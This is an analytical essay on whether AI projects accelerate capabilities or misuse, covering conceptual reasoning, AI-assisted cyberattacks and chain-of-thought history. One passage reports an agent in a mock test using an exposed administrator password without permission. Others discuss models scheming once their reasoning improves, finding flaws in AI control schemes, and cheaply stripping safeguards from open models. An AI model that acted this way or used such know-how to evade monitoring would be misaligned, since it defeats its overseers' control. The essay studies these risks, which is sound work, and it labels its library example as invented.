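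Ren and colleagues' results on calibration illustrate the problem. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. One common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the actual outcomes. Across chat models, it correlated at 95.5% with accuracy, so it is a bad way to compare the calibration of different models. Ren and colleagues accept, however, that it may isolate calibration when a researcher applies several techniques to the same model.

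A low correlation with general ability doesn't prove safety either, because the method used to improve a narrow skill may improve others. Suppose a team reduces stereotyping by training a model to reread each question and check its answer before replying. Bias scores may have little to do with general ability, but rereading and checking would help with mathematics too.

Finally, the Spearman correlation uses only ranks, so it can be 100% even if the best model beats the worst by half a point. It is probably most useful for forecasting which skills will improve anyway as developers train bigger models.

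To find out what a project does, the assessor has to test the same model with and without it on tasks the project was not meant for. Ren and colleagues' component, PC₁, can help to summarise the results. Let Δ be the list of changes in the model's rescaled benchmark scores. The share of the change that lies in the general direction is (Δ · PC₁)² / |Δ|², where |Δ|² is the sum of the squared changes. With four equally weighted benchmarks, each weight in PC₁ is 0.5. A project that raises only one benchmark, by a full standard deviation, then has a general share of 25%, while one that raises all four by half a standard deviation has a share of 100%, though |Δ| is 1 in both cases. Since even a completely narrow gain has a share above zero, the assessor should compare the result with 1/*b*, the share for a gain on one of *b* equally weighted benchmarks.

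Short exam questions wouldn't test most of what the invented library does, so the team repeats its earlier comparison on jobs it didn't have in mind when writing the library. In these results, which are also invented, the time horizon at equal token budgets rises by 20% on office work, as before, by 15% on software projects and by 12% on machine-learning experiments. Exam scores don't change. When the team switches off the browser, the gains outside office work hardly shrink, so memory accounts for nearly all of them. The added ability isn't narrow, because the library helps with any job long enough for notes to matter, including AI research.

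### The dispute over reasoning without checkable answers

In 2026, people working on AI safety argued about the harder case of whether anyone can make models better at philosophy, or at similar reasoning, without also making them better at AI research. These projects aim to help with safety, so they are not neutral in purpose. But they would still produce a skill, which raises the same question of whether that skill stays narrow.

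The skill is called conceptual reasoning. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, define it as reasoning about questions where evidence is limited and nobody can practically verify the answer, so one has to rely heavily on argument. Models tend to be worse at it because current training depends on plentiful data and reliable feedback. A computer can provide that feedback by checking a proof or running a program, but it can't check a theory of how to govern AI. Cooper and colleagues expect that once models can do expert work on reducing AI risk, the models' output might far exceed what people produce unaided. It could then matter a great deal how early models reach that point relative to when they develop dangerous abilities.

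Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny have proposed speeding up the development of the skills AI systems would need to take over alignment research. They think such systems would have to be broadly aligned and good at both AI research and messy conceptual work. They also think handing over the research is safer while models are less capable, so they want to improve conceptual skills early and raise general ability as little as possible. Wei Dai wants AI systems with the strategic competence to help bring about a pause in AI development, but warns that better strategic skill could also make matters worse if the systems are not aligned first. A project on Manifund, a site where donors support charitable projects, is based on the view that conceptual research helps safety more than it helps capabilities.

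Critics reply that the same weaknesses hold AI systems back in both alignment and capabilities research. Models weigh evidence badly, struggle with vague problems and become unreliable when there are no known answers to check against. Fixing these faults to improve AI systems at alignment research will also give AI companies better capabilities researchers. A method for drawing out philosophical reasoning might also draw out other kinds, and companies could copy it from even a vague description. The critics' favourite precedent is step-by-step prompting, which looked like a modest trick but led to today's reasoning models.

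Proponents of these projects accept some of this. *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)*, a mentoring stream description from the AI safety training programme MATS, grants that many of the useful skills, such as coding and some kinds of forecasting, are the ones that cause AI risk and that companies already work on. The disagreement is about the other useful skills.

A researcher who had helped build a dataset on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, told the critics that some of philosophy concerns what is valuable or what one ought to do, and that skill at this needn't help with predicting the results of an experiment. The researcher also argued that philosophy is different from creativity, and that a company wanting more inventive AI researchers has a much better method than training on philosophy. It can have a model attempt a problem a billion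 times and reward the one attempt that contains a clever new idea, because a computer can check which attempt worked. Nobody can reliably pick out that attempt when the problem is philosophical, so the company might end up rewarding nonsense.

The same researcher concedes that training techniques generalise by default, and so prefers other kinds of work. A project could record philosophers' discussions and turn them into training data, build tests for developers to improve against, or do the dull work of writing good questions and grading instructions for an existing technique. Even a technique might stay fairly narrow if it is only useful where answers can't be checked, because developers will use better methods when checking is possible.

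This seems right about datasets but less convincing about tests. A dataset of arguments about consciousness is hard to turn into one about chip design. But a way of grading vague arguments might well help a company decide which research ideas to pursue before it spends money on them, and choosing among untested ideas is part of AI research. A supporter of the proposals doubted that the overlap is large, because much capability progress seems to depend on a few narrow machine-learning skills, such as scaling up the last stages of training and designing new kinds of model. One critic replied that inventing new designs probably takes mainly the general conceptual thinking in question, but neither side had measured the overlap.

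People could use some skills for other purposes even if the model's abilities stay narrow. An AI that is good at lobbying for a pause in AI development would also be good at lobbying against one, and the companies with the best models and the most computation could use it that way. The researcher suggested that training AI to judge whether a pause is needed would be safer, because that helps whichever side is right.

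The index gives mixed evidence. It combines three benchmarks. In the largest, models rate 1,461 arguments against 560 short position texts, and the score depends on how well their ratings match those of human experts. The other two test whether a model's stated beliefs are logically consistent and whether it can reason about problems in decision theory. Scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, as each company's most capable model has improved, which suggests that conceptual reasoning improves with general progress. But Cooper and colleagues note that Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash led their companies' models on many other benchmarks but not on this one, which would not happen if the skill followed general ability perfectly. Both findings come from comparisons across models, so they have all the limits of Ren and colleagues' method.

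### Can a project be both tractable and harmless?

Critics also see a contradiction in the defence. Supporters say improving conceptual reasoning is quite feasible because companies have neglected it. But when someone raises the danger of speeding up AI, supporters say outsiders can hardly improve general ability because companies have already tried everything easy. Critics argue that these claims can't both be true if conceptual reasoning and general ability overlap.

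The researcher answered with an analogy to Ainu, a language of northern Japan with few living speakers. Suppose one of them wants AI models to be able to debate ethics or present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Ainu. Debating ethics in Ainu takes nearly all the same skills as debating it in English. Yet the speaker could make models much better at debating ethics in Ainu without having any idea how to make them better at it in English.

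The analogy works because two tasks can share most of the skills they need without sharing the one that is missing. As a simplified example, on a scale from 0 to 100, let *g* be a model's skill at debating ethics and *a* its command of Ainu. Its performance is *g* in English and about the smaller of *g* and *a* in Ainu. If *g* is 80 and *a* is 20, a good set of Ainu texts could raise its performance in Ainu from 20 to 80 while its performance in English stayed at 80. So the project is tractable and overlaps heavily with a general skill, but doesn't improve that skill.

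But once *a* has passed 80, a model can only get better at debating in Ainu by getting better at debating in general. So if a small amount of data brings a model's weak skill up to the level of its related skills and progress then stops, the gain was probably narrow. If the skill keeps improving past that level, general ability has probably improved too.

Whether philosophy resembles Ainu is an empirical question. The researcher recalled seeing Claude Sonnet 3.5 or 3.7 reason, while answering a decision-theory question, that an action was better "because 0>1", and could not remember these models making such mistakes with numbers elsewhere. The models seem to have been able to do the arithmetic, but not in this unfamiliar setting. If so, the failure resembles the Ainu case, and a few examples should fix it. But this is an anecdote about old models, and a model that struggles with long, vague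 arguments in every subject would have a different problem.

The other part of the defence is that if a small outside team did find a broadly useful technique, a company would probably have found it soon anyway. By this argument, the main drawback of working on general ability is that the team could have spent those months on better work. The researcher therefore considers redundancy a stronger reason than danger to avoid broad techniques, and worries more about skills useful for seizing power that no company trains for.

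Redundancy is a good defence for teams competing with the largest companies. It is weaker for openly available models, whose developers have less money and have tried fewer things. One critic thought it might be easier to advance the best open models, and dangerous to do so. Redundancy also suggests only that a broad gain will tend to be small, not that it will be harmless. It is probably the more relevant defence for the invented library, which competes with free alternatives, because the library helps with machine-learning experiments and so can't be defended as narrow.

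### What training experiments can settle

Direct evidence would come from training a model on one kind of task and testing it on others. The critics point to experiments in which training on logic puzzles improved scores on unrelated mathematics benchmarks. Capability researchers had told the researcher that, at smaller scales, training on one domain usually doesn't help much in others. The researcher counted longer reasoning and training to follow instructions among the exceptions. When the researcher suggested datasets for improving philosophy, capability researchers often answered that the material was too far from what customers ask for to help much. Their answers are mild evidence of narrowness, given that they would have liked the datasets to help.

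The project that trained Qwen to rate arguments is the most relevant experiment on philosophy itself. The model rates each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9, and training shifts its probabilities towards a human expert's rating. The data came from the same collection of arguments that Cooper and colleagues use in their index, and one training run used only 343 critiques. The team repeated the experiment with five different splits of the data into training and test sets. Each time, training improved the model's ratings of critiques it had not seen, and it closed about half the gap to the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8.

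Most of the improvement came from learning to reject bad critiques, especially ones written by other AI models. In one test set, the original Qwen gave 29% of the worthless model-written critiques a score of at least 0.9 out of 1. After training, it scored none of them that high. It may just have learned to stop giving high scores for fluent prose. The improvement remained when the team reworded the critiques, so Qwen had not just memorised particular phrases, but it could still have been relying on other superficial cues that the rewording didn't remove.

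With the standard amount of training, the improvement carried over unevenly to critiques translated into Mandarin, and in two of the five divisions the trained model did worse than the original. When the team trained four times as long on one division, the error in ranking the critiques fell from 0.111 to 0.053 in English and from 0.098 to 0.055 in Mandarin. So a gain that looks narrow after a short training run may spread further after a longer one, and an assessor who tests too early could be falsely reassured.

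This fits the Ainu picture fairly well. A few hundred examples produced a large gain, as one would expect if the model already had most of the ability and was using it badly. But *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports no tests of mathematics, programming or AI research, and judging an argument is easier than producing one. Someone could run the trained and untrained versions on flawed research proposals, some in philosophy and some in machine learning, and see whether the improvement appears in both fields. That test would take little work and would address the dispute more directly than anything either side has offered.

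*A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* (williawa, 2026) accepts that weakness in conceptual reasoning is almost independent of a model's overall ability, but still objects to projects that would fix it. In williawa's view, current models are already somewhat misaligned, and this weakness is a large part of what keeps them from scheming, which means pursuing their own aims while hiding them from the people in charge. The projects' advocates had called scheming "a much more important downside than the effect on timelines", but expected better conceptual reasoning to help safety work more than it would help scheming. If williawa is right, even a perfectly narrow improvement could be dangerous, because it would remove the weakness that had kept the model's other abilities safe.

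## Checking whether the added ability is dangerous in itself

Even if a project brings stronger AI no closer, it may let people, or an agent acting against its user's wishes, do more damage with existing models. An assessor can look for this danger in four steps:

1. Name a harmful task, such as breaking into the computers of every hospital in a region.
2. Find out what now limits a person or an AI system that attempts it.
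3. Test whether the addition removes that limit.
4. Work out who would gain access to the ability.

The task has to be specific, because nobody can test for "misuse" in general. It should also be one that could lead to a catastrophe. A tool that helps students cheat does harm, but it belongs in a different assessment.

The second step matters because removing one limit changes nothing if another still stops everybody. Nielsen (2025) recalls in *ASI existential risk* that Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, believed there was a very simple way to make a bomb. After his remarks appeared in a book, at least two people worked out plausible designs. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built one, perhaps because the nuclear material is so hard to get. If that is the reason, software that improves a bomb design adds almost no risk.

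Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese cult whose leaders tried in the 1990s to bring about the apocalypse. It had more than 10,000 recruits, and one historian writes that the police found enough nerve gas to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens. It seems to have been limited by a lack of competence, and an AI system that supplied that competence would have removed the limit.

When an AI system acts on its own, the harm it can do may be limited by what it can reach. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real-world systems during security tests. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. More skill would have made little difference in those cases, but access to more websites and more time might have.

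For the third step, the assessor can use a harmless stand-in, such as a mock company network. Davidson and colleagues recommend giving the model the best additions available, since a determined user will do the same. Testing people and models together also makes sense. One early agent researched a person online and drafted a deceptive email to them, but made several critical mistakes that would have caused it to fail on its own. A criminal using the agent could simply have corrected them.

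### The safety buffer

A test can only measure what a model does with the additions available today, so Davidson and colleagues treat the result as a lower bound. They propose a safety buffer, in which developers would start taking precautions, such as restricting who can use a model, before it reaches the level of ability they consider dangerous. To create this buffer, developers could lower the success rate that counts as passing a harmful task, or the number of tasks a model has to pass. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, a model passed a task if it succeeded 10% of the time, and it met the threshold once it passed half of the tasks.

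Suppose experts agree that a model becomes dangerous when it succeeds at a certain task half the time, which is odds of 1 (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). Suppose also that additions invented while the model is in use will multiply its odds by 4. A model that succeeds 20% of the time today has odds of 1/4, so it will reach the danger level without retraining, and precautions should start at 20%. If additions could multiply the odds by 9, precautions should start at 10%.

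A ninefold increase is less extreme than it sounds. If a job has ten steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it finishes the whole job about 11% of the time. A harness that catches roughly two-thirds of its mistakes raises the success rate to 93% per step and 48% for the whole job, which multiplies the odds of finishing by about 8. Repetition has a similar effect. Seven independent attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, give about a 52% chance of succeeding at least once. Repetition only helps an attacker who can try again after failing, so the buffer can be narrower for tasks where a failed attempt leads to arrest.

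The model developer is responsible for the buffer, but other people's projects use it up. In the example with a factor of 4, a library that multiplies the odds by 1.2 uses about 13% of the buffer, and eight such libraries would exhaust it if their effects multiplied. The effects probably wouldn't multiply fully, since Davidson and colleagues expect diminishing returns when people combine several additions for the same task.

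Nobody knows how wide a buffer should be, because the right width depends on inventions that don't exist yet. If it is too wide, people lose access to harmless models. Davidson and colleagues think developers could use a narrower buffer if they monitored how people used their models and cut off dangerous uses. But this only works while the model runs on the developer's computers, because a developer can't monitor or withdraw a model that people have downloaded.

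### Cyberattacks in the autumn of 2026

Attackers can combine neutral or even protective software with cheap models. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises on computer security, describes such attacks in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). The attackers used what the NCSC calls agentic offensive frameworks. These harnesses were originally designed for red teaming, in which security staff attack their own organisation to find its weak points. The agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were pairing the frameworks with capable open models, which anyone can download, or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers.

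Artex was the framework attracting the most attention, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it, and attackers reportedly used it to compromise the European Commission in October.

None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited was new. The NCSC wrote that the tools gave a typical attacker "no new capability", but also that all the frameworks contributed to "an uplift in capability". Both statements can be true if the first is about the kinds of attack and the second about their quantity. The frameworks work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn from failure immediately and cost little to run at scale. Within minutes, they can find a forgotten key that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years.

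Attackers also need to do very little to use them. In *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, Johnson (2026) gives an account by Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike of an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker chose the target and asked the model to find a way in, without saying how. The agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes. CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to agents, and Loui said that many of them manage with older open models whose safeguards are easy to overcome.

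This is good evidence that such software can increase harm, though it doesn't show by how much. The NCSC gave no figure for the rise. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that, as recently as 3 November, experts had not observed a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Attacks with these frameworks are also easy to detect, so defenders may be noticing a larger share of them.

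It is hard to separate the frameworks' contribution from that of better models. In July, according to an expert in Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026), hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT than open models, because open models required considerable expertise and computing power. A shift to open models within a few months would be consistent with frameworks having replaced some of that expertise, but better open models could have had the same effect.

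The damage ranged from outages to compromised systems, which was serious for the victims but far from a catastrophe. Future damage could be worse, because the same framework can run stronger models as they appear. On 1 December the NCSC published another warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) explains that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, a mock network with no deliberately planted flaw. The lack of novel attacks in the autumn, when attackers used cheap tools, is therefore little evidence of what the strongest models can do.

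### The share of software flaws that attackers use

Statistics on software flaws look more reassuring. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the number of flaws published in 2026 passed 100,000 in November. AI models are finding many of these flaws, but attackers ignore nearly all of them. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) cites research by the security company VulnCheck showing that attackers had exploited about 1% of AI-discovered flaws as of July. Microsoft's October updates covered 1,415 flaws, of which attackers had exploited one.

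Researchers disagree about how the share of published flaws that attackers exploit is changing. Cisco Talos, a security research group, found that the number of published flaws rose by 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of flaws known to be exploited rose by 37% (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). On those figures, the exploited share fell by about a third. Google puts the growth in exploitation at almost 100% (Woollacott, 2026, *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*). If the number of published flaws roughly doubled, as Talos found, Google's figure implies that the share hardly changed.

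A steady share of exploited flaws is compatible with the rise in attacks that the NCSC described. If attackers exploit 1% of 50,000 flaws one year and 1% of 100,000 the next, the number exploited rises from 500 to 1,000. These statistics also count flaws instead of victims, so they stay the same if attackers use one old flaw against a thousand organisations instead of ten. And a key that someone left exposed usually isn't in the catalogue, because it is one organisation's mistake and not a defect in a product.

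### How neutral software widens access

*Mingbird* is closer to a typical alignment-neutral project than red-teaming frameworks, which have an obvious connection to hacking. It is a free harness for small models that run on an ordinary Windows computer with a consumer graphics card. Wang and Huang (2026) describe it as a way to do everyday jobs with files, code and research.

A model with about two billion parameters scored 0.821 out of 1 with the Mingbird harness and 0.271 with the best of three other harnesses. With the others, it mostly failed because it stopped early. In 53 of 54 runs it stopped within two minutes, although it had at least ninety. Mingbird doesn't let the model stop while files are missing.

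A person who runs a model this way needs no account with an AI company, so no company can see what they are doing or ban them, which removes a safeguard that matters. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for violating its rules on cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that what separates high-risk from low-risk actors is "no longer technical skill but orchestration", meaning roughly the ability to organise models and tools into a sustained operation. A harness automates this orchestration. The sample contains only people Anthropic caught, though, and the most careful attackers may behave differently.

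Mingbird probably adds very little danger today. Wang and Huang tested no harmful tasks, a two-billion-parameter model is weak, and the harness includes protections for the computer it runs on. But people can use the same software with better small models as they appear. The NCSC, in an assessment of how AI will affect cyber threats up to 2027, expects capable open models to make it easier to build specialised tools for both defence and attack.

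### Nielsen's argument about power

Nielsen thinks the fundamental danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI) is "the raw power ASI will confer", and that much of the concern about AI mistakenly emphasizes systems that escape human control. He defines ASI as systems that outperform people at virtually any cognitive task and can also act in the physical world.

He begins by observing that a deep understanding of nature can be used for good and ill. Quantum mechanics led to modern electronics and much of medicine, but it also contributed to nuclear weapons. There may be some cheap, easily made technology that could kill most of humanity. Bostrom calls this possibility the vulnerable world hypothesis. Nobody knows of such a technology yet, but superintelligent systems could find one far sooner than people would, and reduce the expertise needed to use it.

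An aligned system might refuse to help, but Nielsen doesn't expect such refusals to last. Armies, open-source groups and people who value unrestricted knowledge will want systems with fewer limits. Safeguards are also cheap to remove. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic pathogen.

Critics reply that societies have usually dealt with dangerous technologies as they appeared, through policing, screening and treaties. Nielsen agrees that this will work in the short term but doubts that it will keep working if abilities jump faster than institutions can adapt.

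But his argument is about superintelligence, and a browser tool for today's models gives its users a tiny fraction of that power. The argument also doesn't help an assessor choose between projects, since nearly all useful technology gives people some power.

### Skills that would help an AI take over

Some people who work on AI safety worry most about outside projects on skills that would help an AI seize power, because companies neglect those skills. Suppose companies spend 5,000 researcher-years on teaching models to program and none on teaching them to find flaws in control schemes. Two outside researchers could add 0.04% to the programming effort in a year, but if they worked on finding flaws in control schemes instead, they would be the only people doing so.

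The arithmetic measures effort, and the effect could still be small. Finding a hole in monitoring software is partly a programming problem, so models will pick up much of the skill from their ordinary training. The team's dataset adds only what that training leaves out, and it has no effect until somebody trains a model on it. The skill is also useful for defence, because people who design control schemes need to find the flaws before a misaligned AI does. Still, nobody else would supply the missing part, so the team couldn't say that it would have existed anyway.

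### The case from defensive use

Defenders use harnesses too. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, says AI lets people find and fix flaws "faster than ever", and developers of the Linux operating system fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. Johnson reports that Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at America's National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but clears the brush that makes such fires dangerous. The NCSC thinks ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it saw.

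But attackers have an advantage for now. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely, because automated defences aren't mature enough to rely on. If a defender's agent makes a mistake, it may shut down the systems it was supposed to protect, whereas an attacker can usually try again. Repairs carry risks too, and American policymakers have been dealing with outages that seem partly due to the rush to fix flaws found by AI.

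The argument from defensive use is stronger for tools that automatically repair a flaw everywhere than for tools that only find flaws. Automatic repair protects even people who have never heard of the tool. When a tool only finds flaws, organisations must act on its findings to be protected, and attackers can use it against those that don't.

### The case from marginal risk

A project's marginal risk is the harm it makes possible beyond what other available tools already allow. It is often much smaller than the total harm people could do with the project. Nielsen discusses a common argument of this kind, that anyone could find the same dangerous information with a search engine. He considers it reasonable for early AI systems but increasingly weak for current ones, which gather scattered knowledge into a form people can act on. He adds that much of what an outstanding scientist does is put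 together knowledge from the literature.

Marginal risk can also understate the danger of a group of similar tools. Besides Artex, the NCSC named the frameworks Cairn, PentAGI, RedAmon, Xalgorix and Darkmoon. If all six are about equally good, removing any one would barely reduce attacks, because its users would switch to another. Each would then have a marginal risk near zero, even if together they caused much of the autumn's rise. A developer deciding whether to publish a seventh framework can fairly compare it with the other six, but a government or professional body setting a rule for all such frameworks should compare having all of them with having none.

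The baseline should also include how hard the alternatives are to use. A tool that does nothing new may still have a high marginal risk if it takes a minute to install and its rivals take a week. The objection that similar tools already exist is weakest for skills that nobody else is developing, such as finding flaws in control schemes.

### Checking the invented library

The team that wrote the library for memory and browser access takes the four steps. Both the library and the results here are invented. The harmful task is breaking into many organisations that haven't fixed known weaknesses. One limit on attackers is the attention needed to keep track of many targets for weeks, and lasting memory might remove that limit. Professional testers try the task on mock networks with an open model. They succeed in 10% of attempts with the existing free harness, 12% with the library and 30% with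 a purpose-built attack framework.

Skilled attackers gain nothing from the library because they already use the attack framework, which less skilled people can't set up. Suppose 1,000 of these less skilled people would each make one attempt with the existing harness, and 100 would succeed. Because the library is easier to install, 1,500 would try with it and 180 would succeed. Of the 80 extra break-ins, 20 would come from the higher success rate among the original 1,000 people and 60 from the 500 newcomers. An assessor who compared only the success rates would miss three-quarters of the increase.

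Eighty extra break-ins would be harmful, but not catastrophic unless they hit something critical or happened together. The team also has to consider what an agent might do on its own, so it gives the agent long office tasks on a mock system where someone has left an administrator's password in view, and counts how often the agent uses the password without permission. This happens in 1 of 200 runs with the existing harness and 3 of 200 with the library. The difference could easily be luck, and the team would need about 1,500 runs with each to have a good chance of detecting a true rise from 0.5% to 1.5%.

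## When a project's methods or products feed back into AI development

A project that gives nobody a dangerous skill can still add to the risk if it helps developers build stronger models. It can do so in three ways:

1. Developers copy its method into the training of their next models.
2. People pay for what it makes possible, and the revenue attracts investment in AI.
3. AI researchers use it in their own work and finish sooner.

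An assessor has to look for each of these separately, because a free tool that earns no money may still save researchers hours a day, and a popular consumer product may be useless to them.

### Moving a method into training

A prompting trick or a harness changes what a model does without changing its weights, but a developer can often make the change permanent through training. The developer runs the model with the trick or harness on many problems, keeps the successful attempts, and trains the original model on them. The new model can then do some of what previously required the trick or harness, and the developer can apply the same aid to the new model and repeat the process. In the scaffold experiments mentioned earlier, a large enough model trained this way outperformed the harnessed model it had learned from.

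Developers can probably copy a method if it works on several models, if software can check whether it succeeded, and if an outsider could rebuild it from the published description. The most direct evidence that they have done so is a technical report that describes training on the method's output. The lack of such a report proves little, since AI companies keep much of their training secret.

### Chain of thought, from a text adventure to reasoning models

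The clearest case is chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. It goes back to AI Dungeon, a game in which the player types what a character does and a language model writes what happens next. One version ran on GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 and which got most multiplication problems wrong. The writer Gwern recounts in *NN Inner Monologue* that in July 2020 players and early customers of OpenAI found that GPT-3 could solve such a problem if they set up a fictional conversation in which a character worked through it step by step.

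Gwern explains this by pointing out that the chance of a mistake somewhere grows with each step, as in the ten-step job described earlier. Writing the steps down makes each one easier and gives the model a working memory. On a five-step problem, raising the success rate of each step from 90% to 99% raises the overall success rate from 59% to 95%. A model might have to be more than ten times as large to get that improvement from size alone. GPT-3 didn't show its working by default because people rarely do so in the kind of text it learned from.

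*You can probably amplify GPT3 directly* describes how a LessWrong user got GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers through AI Dungeon, in an early, small version of Christiano's amplification. The user first had the model break the job into steps. One copy of GPT-3 then took the first number off the list while another kept the running total. GPT-3 had trouble with large sums, and the user almost gave up several times. A reader who tried a similar opening got a muddled answer.

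GPT-3 enthusiasts discussed the trick widely, but it took longer to reach the research literature. EleutherAI, an open research group, rediscovered it, as did several academic groups, who called it "scratchpad" or "chain of thought". In *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, Matuschak counts 19 months between the GPT-3 paper and the paper that gave the technique its usual name. Throughout that time, a model that OpenAI had already released was much more capable than most people thought.

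Developers then built the technique into their models. Gwern writes that by 2023 it was standard to train models on step-by-step solutions that models had written, and that this had led to large gains. OpenAI went further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. According to the online history Neuron Makers, OpenAI's models learned to recognise when their reasoning had gone wrong and to change course. These "reasoning models" were new in 2024, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released one, R1, for anyone to download, along with a full technical paper.

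Chain of thought, a trick that players found in a game, became part of how developers build their strongest systems, and the gains have been very large. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) mentions that in May 2026 an OpenAI reasoning model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one attempt. Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* lists an estimate by Woodruff and colleagues (2026) that leading models without chain of thought succeed half the time on problems of about three minutes. METR's time horizons for models that can reason and use tools run to hours. The tasks differ, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

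### Did the slow spread of the idea slow progress?

If so, people who find such a trick could delay progress by keeping quiet about it. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, written at the AI safety company Conjecture in early 2023, makes this claim. It says that chain of thought took a few years to spread beyond a small circle around AI Dungeon, and that the delay "drastically slowed down progress along the growth curve".

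Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who has worked at DeepMind, asked the Conjecture writers why they believed the word "drastically" was justified. They answered that many groups had trained models on chains of thought once the idea was public, including Google with PaLM, its most powerful model at the time. They added that the technique made models more impressive, which brought in investment, and that early investment compounds. Shah doubted that compounding adds anything. He argued that if capability grows in proportion to its current level, a discovery that saves the whole field a month of work brings every later milestone forward by a month, however early the discovery comes. He also wanted them to write down equations and put numbers in them.

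Another participant thought the delay had almost no effect, arguing that chain of thought became popular when models became good enough to use it and that people inside AI companies had already talked about it many times. They also asked what significant gain had come from training models on it, since ChatGPT didn't seem to use it. That was a fair question in 2023, but training on chain of thought has since produced significant gains in reasoning models.

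The technique was important, but the delay in publicizing it may not have mattered. About a year and a half, not "a few years", passed between the players' discovery and the best-known paper. If the idea was the only thing missing, earlier publicity could have brought reasoning models forward by up to that long. But developers still took more than two years after the paper to produce them. Earlier publicity would have changed little if they were waiting for better underlying models, but it could have sped them up if they needed those years to work out the training. Someone could test this by applying current training methods to a model of GPT-3's size that has seen only text from before mid-2020. If it learned to reason well, the idea was probably the bottleneck.

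It is also doubtful that secrecy caused the delay. Ngo (2026), in *What just happened?*, writes that Janus, an early experimenter with language models, knew about chain of thought more than a year before it became mainstream but did not publicise it widely for fear of speeding up AI. But according to Gwern, enthusiasts were already discussing the technique in public. The delay probably came from the lack of a paper with benchmark results that researchers trusted. In a reply to Ngo, a member of a research group in Prague recalled discussing scratchpads and harnesses in early 2023 and deliberately writing nothing about them. Both became common anyway. Secrecy may slow the spread of an idea that only one group has, but it seems to have little effect when hobbyists keep discovering the idea themselves.

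In the invented library example, the team finds two developers of open models who already train on long sessions recorded with similar software. Developers could therefore also copy the library's method of choosing which notes to save and fetch. But any of the library's free rivals would serve them nearly as well, so the team can claim only the small part of the gain that its own method adds.

### The Visible Thoughts Project

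In November 2021, shortly before the chain-of-thought paper, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced a dataset built on a related idea. MIRI, a research group known for its pessimism about AI risk, hypothesized that training language models "to produce visible thoughts" could make them more understandable. MIRI added that this might also make them more capable, though that was not the goal.

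The dataset would contain games in the style of AI Dungeon, with notes on what a human author would be thinking while running the game, such as what the player was probably paying attention to or where the tension in the plot lay. A model trained on it would first write a thought and then use it to write the next piece of story. If the method worked, an ordinary reader could predict from the thoughts where the story was going, and changing a thought would change the story.

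MIRI offered $20,000 for each of the first ten games. It offered another $1 million to anyone who showed they could produce a hundred more. Each game would have about 1,000 steps and 300,000 words, most of them describing thoughts, and would take a skilled author around two months. The first partial game to meet the standard had 266 steps and earned its team $5,320.

Nate Soares, who wrote the announcement, expected the plot and the game world to become more coherent if the training worked. He also saw that the gain might spread beyond games. The project could help align powerful AI only if it did, so the generality that made the project useful also made it risky, and no redesign could have kept the benefit without the risk.

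MIRI's policy was to try such projects privately first, and to go public only if the benefit to alignment outweighed the likely gain in capability. A private attempt in mid-2021 moved too slowly. MIRI decided to go ahead in public because other groups were publishing related work and the expected gain in capability was modest.

MIRI closed the project in 2024. Its *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that the group had hoped to get a new kind of dataset and to find someone who could build an organisation around it, but did neither. Machine learning had also changed, so a dataset that would have helped in 2022 might not help two years later.

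Reasoning models have since shown that training a model to write out its thoughts can make it much more capable. They learned by practicing on problems with checkable answers and did not need millions of words of human introspection. MIRI never completed its dataset, so the project probably had almost no effect on AI progress. But MIRI's staff had expected the gain from writing out thoughts to be "relatively modest", and it proved far larger, which is a reason to distrust similar forecasts.

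The evidence on understanding is less encouraging. People can read a reasoning model's written steps, but those steps may not produce its answer. When researchers removed half of what models had written while solving mathematics problems, performance barely suffered. This is close to MIRI's own test, in which changing the thoughts should change the result. Developers may also keep the gain in capability but drop the readable text that was meant to justify it. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work outside the usual sequential reasoning.

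### Human feedback, ChatGPT and investment

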